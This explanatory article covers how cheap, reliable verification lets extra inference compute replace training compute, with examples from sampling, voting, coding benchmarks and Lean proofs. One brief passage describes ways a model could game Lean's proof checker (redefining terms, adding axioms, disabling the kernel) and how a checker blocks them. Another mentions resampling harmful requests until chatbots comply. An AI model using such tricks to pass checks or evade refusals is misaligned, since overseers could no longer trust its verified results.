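# Why Trading Training Compute for Inference Compute Depends on Cheap Answer Verification

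## Training compute, inference compute and the verifier

Training compute is the computation developers use once to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They run text, images or game positions through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time someone runs it. More of either usually improves the results, so within limits one can replace the other. For example, a developer can train a large model and take its first answer, or train a smaller one, generate a hundred answers and keep the best.

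Keeping the best answer requires a verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores answers when the model is used. The verifier may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a set of tests for a piece of code, a second model that grades answers, or a person who reads them. If it is reliable and takes little compute or labour, extra inference compute can replace training compute over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The range is much smaller if the verifier is unreliable or takes a lot of compute or labour.

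### Exchange at equal performance

A developer trades training compute for inference compute by cutting training by some factor and raising inference until the system performs as well as before. The exchange rate is how much extra inference this takes. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a simple example. A lab uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it for all its users. If ten times more training makes up for ten times less inference, the lab can use 10 units for each and serve its users equally well with 20 units instead of 101.

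In general, suppose that saving $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training compute requires $\alpha$ more orders of magnitude of inference compute. Starting from training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$, every combination $(10^{-\beta t}\,T,\; 10^{\alpha t}\,I)$ then performs equally well, for any $t$. Total compute is lowest where $\alpha I = \beta T$, which means that a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of it should go to training. If saving one order of magnitude of training requires two of inference, that fraction is two thirds. The formula holds only over the range in which inference compute can replace training compute, and the size of that range depends on the verifier.

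### Ways to spend more at inference

The most direct way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a longer chain uses more compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to lengthen the chain. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to look again at what it has written. Nothing outside the model checks the result, but accuracy rose as the researchers did this two, four and six times.

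Majority voting samples many answers to the same question and submits the most frequent one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for written-out reasoning and, with 40 samples per question, improved arithmetic accuracy in all four language models tested. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition that many routes lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong ones. Voting needs no verifier, but it does need answers that can match, such as numbers. If a model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples only makes voting more likely to select it.

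In best-of-n sampling, the verifier scores n answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. This can produce a correct answer even when the model almost never finds one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p$ = 1/1,000, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. A vote over the same five thousand answers would almost certainly pick a wrong one, because only about five of them are right. Averaging this probability over a set of problems gives coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses coverage to plan training and repeated sampling under a joint budget. Returns diminish because, according to *Towards Better Exploration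 in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), each further problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved.

Search works on partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, the verifier rates them, and the system extends only the promising ones. This avoids finishing a proof with an error in its second line, but it requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work, which is often harder than judging a final answer. Developers also combine these methods. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that none was best in every case.

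### Hex, and the estimates of 2023

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of the trade between training and inference compute using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play it with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and uses a tree search over possible moves to find better moves than its first guess. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these networks at different stages of training, had them play one another, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. In a further experiment, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied how much they searched before each move, from a single position up to 512.

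Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same Elo rating with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, until the search was down to the minimum of one position.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected inference to need far less compute than training. Jones's explanation was that a search before a move has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. The paper also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a toy game where each side draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, which is best-of-n sampling with a perfect verifier. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence.

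Hex is a favourable case for this trade, though, because the rules determine the winner of every finished game and a program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly. In the middle of a game, the search still relies on the network's estimate of who is ahead, but training has corrected that estimate using the actual results of many games. Even so, larger searches helped each network less and less until its performance levelled off, and the search sizes covered less than three orders of magnitude.

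The specific claim about verifiers goes back to *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an Epoch AI report that compared several techniques. It estimates that with repeated sampling, about 6 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace 3 of training compute when answers are easy to verify. When verification is hard, about 1.45 can replace 1, as in the report's example of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. For tree search in games, the report estimates that up to 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace 1.6 of training compute, but this range shrinks suddenly towards zero as a player approaches perfect play.

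In these figures, cheap verification lets inference compute replace more training compute, but at a worse exchange rate. When verification is cheap, each order of magnitude cut from training compute requires two orders of magnitude more inference compute, and a model with a thousandth of the training compute can catch up by using a million times the inference compute. When verification is expensive, each order of magnitude requires only 1.45, but the trade stops at a tenth of the training compute and about 28 times the inference compute.

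Increasing inference compute by a factor of a million can be worthwhile for one valuable problem, because a single answer takes so little compute relative to training. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and a single pass through the network takes about 3 × 10¹¹. One pass produces one token, a word or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a million such answers take 3 × 10²⁰, a thousandth of the training compute. Doing this for a thousand problems would take as much compute as training the model again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use but must pay for inference each time, though the price of any given level of capability drops quickly.

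In July 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically relevant tasks to have answers that are easy to verify. They thought such tasks would be limited to concrete goals inside formal systems, and named hacking and chip design as the more likely cases of practical importance. But their examples of easy verification already included writing a program that passes automatic tests. Software is a large part of the economy, so the number of economically relevant tasks that are easy to verify depends heavily on how often a program that passes its tests also does what its user wants.

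Later writers have mostly kept to the lower range. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord condensed both sets of results into a rule of thumb that one order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. He added that the gains are largest where a solution is objectively verifiable. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla found that, on a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that larger models reached with about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is close to the rate in Hex.

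### What a verifier needs

Inference compute can replace a large amount of training compute only if the verifier meets three conditions. It must take little compute compared with a new attempt, rarely accept wrong answers, and stay reliable when a system uses it to select among many candidates.

The first reason the trade depends on verification that takes little compute is that checking answers uses part of the inference budget. If checking an answer takes 99 times as much compute as producing one, 99% of the inference compute goes into checking, and a fixed budget produces only a hundredth as many answers as it would without checking.

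The second requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose again that a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and that the verifier passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. A thousand attempts then yield about one right answer and ten false accepts (wrong answers that pass). The system can't tell these eleven apart, so it submits the right one about 9% of the time. More sampling doesn't help, because false accepts increase in proportion to right answers. A useful verifier's false accept rate must be well below the model's success rate. If the model finds one right answer in a million attempts, the verifier must accept fewer than one in a million wrong answers, and very few checks outside formal mathematics come near that.

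The third property is separate because an error rate measured on ordinary answers may not hold for the highest-scoring ones. Picking the top score from thousands favours good answers, but also answers that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026), which defines a verifier by much the same three properties, includes a small demonstration. The task was to recover a hidden program of four steps, each a simple operation such as doubling or negating a number. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. One verifier ran each candidate, and the other was a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 scored programs per task to estimate quality from which operations appeared and how often.

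A single random candidate had an average true score of 0.08. When the verifier that ran the programs picked the best of 2,048, the average rose to 0.83. With the statistical verifier, the true quality of the picks peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10, even as the verifier's own scores kept climbing. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling, so a decline is not inevitable. But in both experiments, the statistical verifier fell further behind the one that ran the programs.

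These properties overlap with a better-known list. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five conditions that make it easy to train AI on a task:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Verification takes few resources when it is fast and can be done at scale. An answer can be called wrong only if people agree on what counts as good. Being able to rank answers matters a great deal in training and in search, where a system has to improve gradually, but much less when a verifier only has to accept or reject finished answers.

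Wei's fourth condition, that the check correlate with quality as tightly as possible, is an awkward fit because correlation describes all the answers, while selection acts only on the top few. In Reddy and Karmakar's larger program experiment, a verifier whose scores correlated at about 0.5 with the truth delivered only a third of the benefit of an exact one when it chose among 4,096 candidates. On real coding problems, they found that LLM judges (language models prompted to grade answers) correlated at only 0.12 but still delivered about three quarters of the benefit when choosing among 32. A respectable correlation is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will do well when choosing among many candidates, and a poor one doesn't rule out that it will do well when choosing among a few.

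### Answer keys are not verifiers

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Anyone with the answer key to a mathematics competition can quickly mark a proposed answer. A coding website can quickly check a new submission if it already has thorough tests.

An answer key exists because somebody has already solved the problem. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems for measuring AI systems, has a key for grading, and a developer can train a model against it. A user with a new problem has no key. Reddy and Karmakar list mathematics with checkable answers, alongside formal proof and code with tests, among the fields that have a sound verifier that is easy to run. This is true for training and grading, but not for an engineer who wants the value of an integral that nobody has computed before. If a model returns a hundred answers with seven different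 values, the engineer can take a vote, ask another model, or work through the derivation by hand, but has no answer key to check them against.

Some tasks have a verifier at the time of use because the problem itself contains the test. Anyone can check a filled-in Sudoku against the rules without a published solution, and a formal proof is similar. Code is an intermediate case because someone has to write tests for each new program, though this usually takes less effort than writing the program.

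The distinction affects how to read published scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models submit repeatedly raised their results on all five benchmarks in its main suite, and that oracle feedback, in which the model learns from the grader whether its answer was right, helped most where it let the model keep searching. Such scores measure what a model could do with a perfect verifier. So does coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct, whether or not anyone could identify that answer without the key.

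### When checking is as hard as solving

The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from puzzles, passwords and equations, but it fails more often than those examples suggest. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means redoing it, and data-processing code, where following someone else's program can take as long as writing your own. Checking can also be harder than solving. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose but would take years to test for health benefits.

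The halting problem is an extreme case of an answer being harder to check than to produce. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A verifier can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that plainly stop or come with a proof that they do. Such a cautious verifier rejects many good answers in order to accept almost no bad ones, so the system needs more attempts. This approach works less well when flaws are hidden. If someone points to a security hole in a piece of software, an expert can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that there are no holes requires considering every input an attacker might try.

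The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that solutions to problems outside mathematics are normally hard to check. The essay disputes the view, which Wentworth attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that solutions are generally easy to verify and that people can therefore safely delegate work to AI. Wentworth gives everyday examples in the discussion below the essay. A buyer can't easily tell which refrigerator will serve them best over the years. A customer who receives a large chunk of C code from a contractor would find it as much work to specify formally what the code should do as to write it. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and it fails on launch, the person who made one connector may never learn whether the connector was at fault.

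Commenters objected that this standard is too strict. A buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth the money, and people gain enormously from relying on work they could not have done themselves. These commenters read Christiano as making a comparative claim, that evaluating a thing of a given complexity takes less effort than producing it. Others defended Wentworth by arguing that an author can stay within methods they understand, while a checker has to handle whatever work they are given.

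If checking an answer is easier than finding it, that may well be enough to justify delegating work to a trusted expert. It is not enough for trading training compute for inference compute, because there the effort of checking has to be compared with the effort of generating one more attempt. A mathematician might check in an afternoon a proof that took a colleague three years to find, but a model can produce another plausible and wrong proof in a few minutes for very little money. An afternoon is very long compared with those few minutes, and no one could check a million proofs at that rate.

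## Sampling many answers to mathematics and coding problems

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling goes with an automatic check and without one. They had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and counted the problems that at least one attempt solved. They used five sets of problems:

- GSM8K, grade-school word problems in mathematics (128 problems);
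- MATH, harder word problems (128);
- MiniF2F-MATH, problems from MATH restated in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs (130);
- CodeContests, competitive programming problems with test cases that the model does not see (140);
- SWE-bench Lite, real bug reports and requests, called issues, from public software projects, where a solution has to edit the project's code and pass its tests (300).

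On the first four sets, the researchers drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All answers to a problem came from the same prompt and differed only because the model picks its words partly at random. On SWE-bench Lite, where a single attempt is a long exchange with software tools, the cheap open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per issue.

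The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which leaves two of the 128 problems unsolved. But word problems come with no tests, so a system without the answer key has to pick one of the 10,000 answers. The researchers tried majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same increase in samples, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

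Both coverage figures somewhat overstate how useful the models are in practice. An issue counts toward the 56% if any attempt passes the tests that grade the benchmark, but a programmer with a new issue doesn't have those tests. Tests also miss some wrong programs. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a thesis that extends the experiment, describes a later system that had to choose among its answers without the grading tests. It wrote ten candidate edits for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark from which people had removed unsolvable issues. At least one edit was right for 69.8% of the issues, but the edit the system submitted was right for 57.4%.

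The grading on MATH checks only the final answer, so the figure can include problems solved by luck or faulty reasoning. Brown read samples of right answers to problems that the Llama models solved less than a tenth of the time, and only about a third had sound reasoning. The rest relied on false assumptions or wrong calculations. Ten thousand tries at a question with a short numerical answer will include some lucky guesses. Luck probably explains much of the result for Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, whose coverage of MATH rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess is far less likely to pass, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 tries.

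### Estimating coverage

A researcher could measure coverage at 100 samples by drawing 100 answers per problem and checking whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on the luck of that one draw. The usual method is to draw a larger number $N$, count the right answers $C_i$ to each problem $i$, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers contain at least one right one. Averaged over $P$ problems, this is

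$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. If two of ten answers to a problem are right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only wrong ones, so the problem adds 0.78 to the sum at $k = 5$. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) still uses this estimator but cautions that a model with no right answers to a problem in the sample may be able to solve it on rare occasions.

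Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve fits most of their coverage measurements. If $c$ is coverage and $k$ the number of samples, then

$$c \approx e^{-a k^{-b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted to each model and problem set. A large $a$ means that a model starts low, and a small $b$ means that its coverage climbs slowly. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, $a$ is 1.33 and $b$ is 0.43, so the curve runs from 26% at one sample through 61% at ten and 83% at a hundred to 97% at ten thousand. On CodeContests, $a$ is 3.88 and $b$ is 0.11, and the same ten thousand samples lift the curve only from 2% to 24%.

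The curve is useful for forecasting coverage. Brown fitted it to coverage at up to 100 samples and predicted coverage at 10,000 samples with an average error of 2.53 percentage points, excluding the formal proofs of MiniF2F-MATH. Forecasts were poor on that benchmark, with an error of 19 points for the smaller Llama model.

### Unequal difficulty

The smaller Llama model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would all fail with probability $0.73^{10}$, about 4%, so coverage would be 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the samples from 2024 and found that coverage was actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

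The average can be misleading. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 4% of the time. The average is again 27%. After ten tries per problem, the model has solved nearly all of the easy half but only about a third of the hard half, so coverage is 67%. Most of the tries on the easy problems were unnecessary, since one or two would usually have been enough.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate $s$, coverage is at most $1-(1-s)^k$, and any spread in difficulty lowers it below this limit. They describe the attempts as correlated, but nearly all of that correlation comes from differences between problems. Repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent.

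Differences in difficulty between problems also explain the shape of the coverage curve. On a single problem with success rate $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Coverage of a problem set approaches its limit much more slowly, as a power law, so each tenfold increase in $k$ shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how the exponential curves add up to a power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

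After $k$ attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with a success rate well above $1/k$, but probably not those with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with a success rate under $1/k$. If the density of problems with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, that share is proportional to $k^{-b}$, where $b$ is the exponent in the fitted curve. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a tail of very hard problems always produces the power law and, under mild conditions, is the only thing that does. Once coverage is high, taking ten times as many samples leaves 37% of the remaining problems unsolved if the exponent is 0.43, and 78% if it is 0.11.

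The explanation also accounts for an exception to the power law. Other researchers had tried to get chatbots to answer harmful requests by sending many variants of each one. The success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for one version of Llama 3. That model answered every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

The exponent thus depends on the problem set as much as on the model. Removing the hardest problems from a benchmark makes the same model's coverage climb faster. The curve is of limited help to someone with one hard problem, because they can't learn from it whether the model's success rate on that problem is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

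Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar considered splitting the MATH samples between the smaller Llama model and Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. If the two models failed independently, the mix would gain 5 percentage points, but it gained 1.6. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems tested.

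### From coverage curves to an exchange rate

Coverage curves can be used to measure how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of samples, with the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. The curves of models from the same family had nearly the same shape, and a small model's curve closely matched a larger model's when shifted sideways. On a logarithmic scale, a sideways shift multiplies the number of samples by a constant factor. If that factor is four, the small model needs four times as many samples as the larger one to reach any given coverage.

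When two fitted curves share the same $b$, this factor is

$$\frac{k_\text{small}}{k_\text{large}} = \left(\frac{a_\text{small}}{a_\text{large}}\right)^{1/b}.$$

On CodeContests, both Llama models have $b = 0.11$, while $a$ is 3.88 for the smaller model and 2.52 for the larger, so the smaller model needs about 50 samples for each one from the larger model. On MATH, where $b$ is about four times as large, the smaller model needs only four or five samples for each one from the larger model. When coverage rises slowly with additional samples, a model needs many more samples to make up for a modest initial gap.

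A sample from the smaller model also takes less compute. Adjusting for answer length, Iyengar estimates that one answer from the larger model takes as much compute as 7.8 answers from the smaller one on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests. Four small-model answers to a MATH problem therefore take about half the compute of one large-model answer, while 50 small-model programs take almost five times the compute of one large-model program. Training the larger model on the same amount of text takes about nine times as much compute. On CodeContests, then, a developer could cut training compute about ninefold by raising inference compute about fivefold. On MATH, the smaller model would save compute in both training and inference.

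But this saving on MATH requires the answer key. With the key as a perfect verifier, four or five samples from the smaller model make up for a ninefold difference in training compute. Without it, Iyengar found, majority voting over the smaller model's answers levels off near 43%, even with ten thousand samples. The fitted curve puts the larger model at about 47% with a single answer.

The same logic applies to money. Using June 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts per SWE-bench Lite issue by the DeepSeek model with one attempt by each of two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models used the same software tools.

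| Model | Attempts per issue | Price per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by a cheaper model solved more issues than one attempt by a stronger, more expensive model, for less than a third of the price. This comparison again uses the benchmark's own tests to select the successful attempt from the five, while the stronger models' results need no selection because they come from single attempts.

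These rates are for models from 2024. By the time of Brown's thesis, the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite solved 55% of the problems, almost as many as the DeepSeek model had solved with 250 attempts at each. Repeated sampling may also add less to models trained with newer methods. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a common pattern in which training a model to reason raises its success rate on the first attempt but lowers its coverage over many attempts.

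### How majority voting works

Majority voting was one of the methods that stalled on MATH. It stalled because the software compares only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them, and picks the most common one, even if it has no more than half of the votes.

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model assigns to it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

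*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how quickly voting settles on the model's most likely answer. If a question has $m$ possible answers and the most likely one leads the second most likely by $\gamma$ in probability, then $K$ votes select it with probability at least $1-(m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. With three possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, a thousand votes select it at least 98% of the time. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes required for the same guarantee.

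Suppose that each question on a test has three possible answers, and that half of the questions are clear and half are misleading. On a clear question, the model gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. On a misleading question, it gives the right answer 40% of the time, a tempting wrong answer 50% of the time and the other wrong answer 10% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the accuracy of the vote is as follows.

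| Votes | Clear questions | Misleading questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 9 | 99% | 37% | 68% |
| 100 | 100% | 14% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy rises at first because a few votes are enough to get the clear questions right, where the right answer has a big lead. On the misleading questions, a wrong answer leads by only a little, so it takes more votes to win consistently. By a thousand votes, the system gets every misleading question wrong, and its overall accuracy is lower than with a single sample.

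Chen, Davis and colleagues found this rise and fall in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge 500 factual claims by choosing among four verdicts, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence". Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, and more votes made that verdict nearly certain to win. On a hard one, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so enough votes always produced the wrong one.

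Whether accuracy falls with more votes depends on the mix of questions, but it always has a ceiling. As the number of votes grows without limit, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Bay and Yearick find that voting usually reaches this ceiling within a few dozen samples. Coverage can keep rising long after that.

Average accuracy can also stay fairly steady while accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 64 times each. Compared with taking a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting greatly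 raised the chance of being right on a few questions.

In this experiment, agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which votes to trust. Among the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for the stronger model and 28.6% of the time for the weaker one. Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and the questions were far too hard for them, so agreement may well be a better guide for larger models. But people use repeated sampling mainly for questions that are hard for the model, where its most common answer is least reliable.

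Voting needs answers that match, so it doesn't work for essays or for most programs and proofs, where nearly every answer is worded differently and gets a single vote. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their study to tasks with few possible answers. For mathematics, Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal statements into a language such as Lean, so that a proof checker can replace the vote.

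## Formal proofs, where the verifier does not accept errors

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A Lean file states a theorem with its assumptions and then gives a proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$ and show that $a + b = 2(m+n)$. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, three standard axioms and results it has already checked. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

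People writing proofs in Lean rarely write out every step. They use tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into detailed steps. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean's kernel checks the steps the tactic produces. For the same reason, a language model can write a thousand wrong proofs for each right one without the wrong ones being accepted.

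A model could still try to get around the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a submission could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, assume the result as an extra axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. They block these tricks with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compares the theorem and every definition behind it with a trusted copy, rejects extra axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in isolation. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them.

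Because a formal verifier accepts virtually no incorrect proofs, a system can submit any attempt that passes, and every gain in coverage improves the results. Without a formal check, a person has to look for the good attempts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 candidate solutions to open problems, written in ordinary language, and found only 6.5% of them meaningfully correct. At that rate, an expert would read about fifteen solutions to find a good one.

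### How AlphaProof learns from checked proofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learns to write Lean proofs by trial and error. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching silver-medal level (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

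The system treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a position as the facts proved so far and the current goal, a move as a tactic, and the reward as 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. A neural network proposes tactics, and a tree search explores them, as in the AlphaZero programs that Jones trained to play Hex. After each move, Lean checks that the step is valid and lists what remains to prove. A valid step may not help complete the proof, so the network also has to estimate which positions are promising.

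This kind of learning needs far more formal problems than people had written. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements. Translation mistakes probably did little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

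For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at inference time. It generates many variants of the target problem, tries to prove them and learns from the proofs that the verifier accepts before it returns to the original. This training counts as inference compute because its purpose is to solve a single problem, even though it changes the network. Without a reliable verifier, the network would also train on incorrect proofs.

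### Results against budget

Newer systems can do well without such specialised training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) connects general-purpose language models to Lean in a simple loop. The model edits a proof file in small steps, and after each edit Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the program rejects the proof, a language model summarises what has been proved, what failed and which known results might help, and the loop continues from the same file. The loop stops only when a proof passes or the money runs out. Successful attempts took up to 1,123 such rounds or 95 hours of work.

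The researchers tested h1 on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled in ordinary language. Each model made one attempt per conjecture.

| Model | Budget per conjecture | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

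For both DeepSeek and Gemini, these figures imply that spending ten times as much would leave about three quarters of the remaining conjectures unsolved, so hard problems stay expensive even with a perfect verifier. The coverage curve for competitive programming gives a similar figure, 78%, for ten times as many samples.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, came within two conjectures of the others' 66 at a lower price. But on 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, it solved only 43 at a cap of $14.35 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. These figures are prices rather than amounts of compute, and the developers of the closed models don't publish their training compute, so the results don't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute.

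How a system uses Lean also affects the price. With the same model and a $20 budget per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 undergraduate competition problems, while AxProverBase, an earlier loop that rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, solved 18. Part of the difference came from AxProverBase's attempts to import library files that did not exist, which caused 42% of its failed compilations. Frequent feedback also lets a model repair a nearly finished proof instead of starting again. On five open problems, a single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Taking the best of three shorter attempts cost $202 for at least the same success rate.

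Checking can be slow. On a sixth problem, all sixteen h1 attempts ended because Lean ran out of time. A correct argument can also fail because it relies on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, and proving that result in Lean may take more work than the argument itself. Such failures increase the compute needed to find a proof, but they don't make Lean accept a wrong one.

### The price of an open problem

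*FrontierMath Erdős* and a second benchmark, *OEIS Open* (2026), report the cost of solving problems that nobody had solved before. *OEIS Open* contains 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With one attempt per conjecture and a cap of $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Each model's average cost per settled conjecture was between $6 and $10. That average appears to leave out failed attempts, since the most expensive success cost $47. If every failure used the full $50, Claude's cost per success would be about $127.

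The 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* are much harder. They come from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a website that collects these questions, picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. Five models each had a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the others solved none. Its total budget was $20,400, so each solution cost up to about $10,000.

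### Guidance during the search or confirmation afterwards

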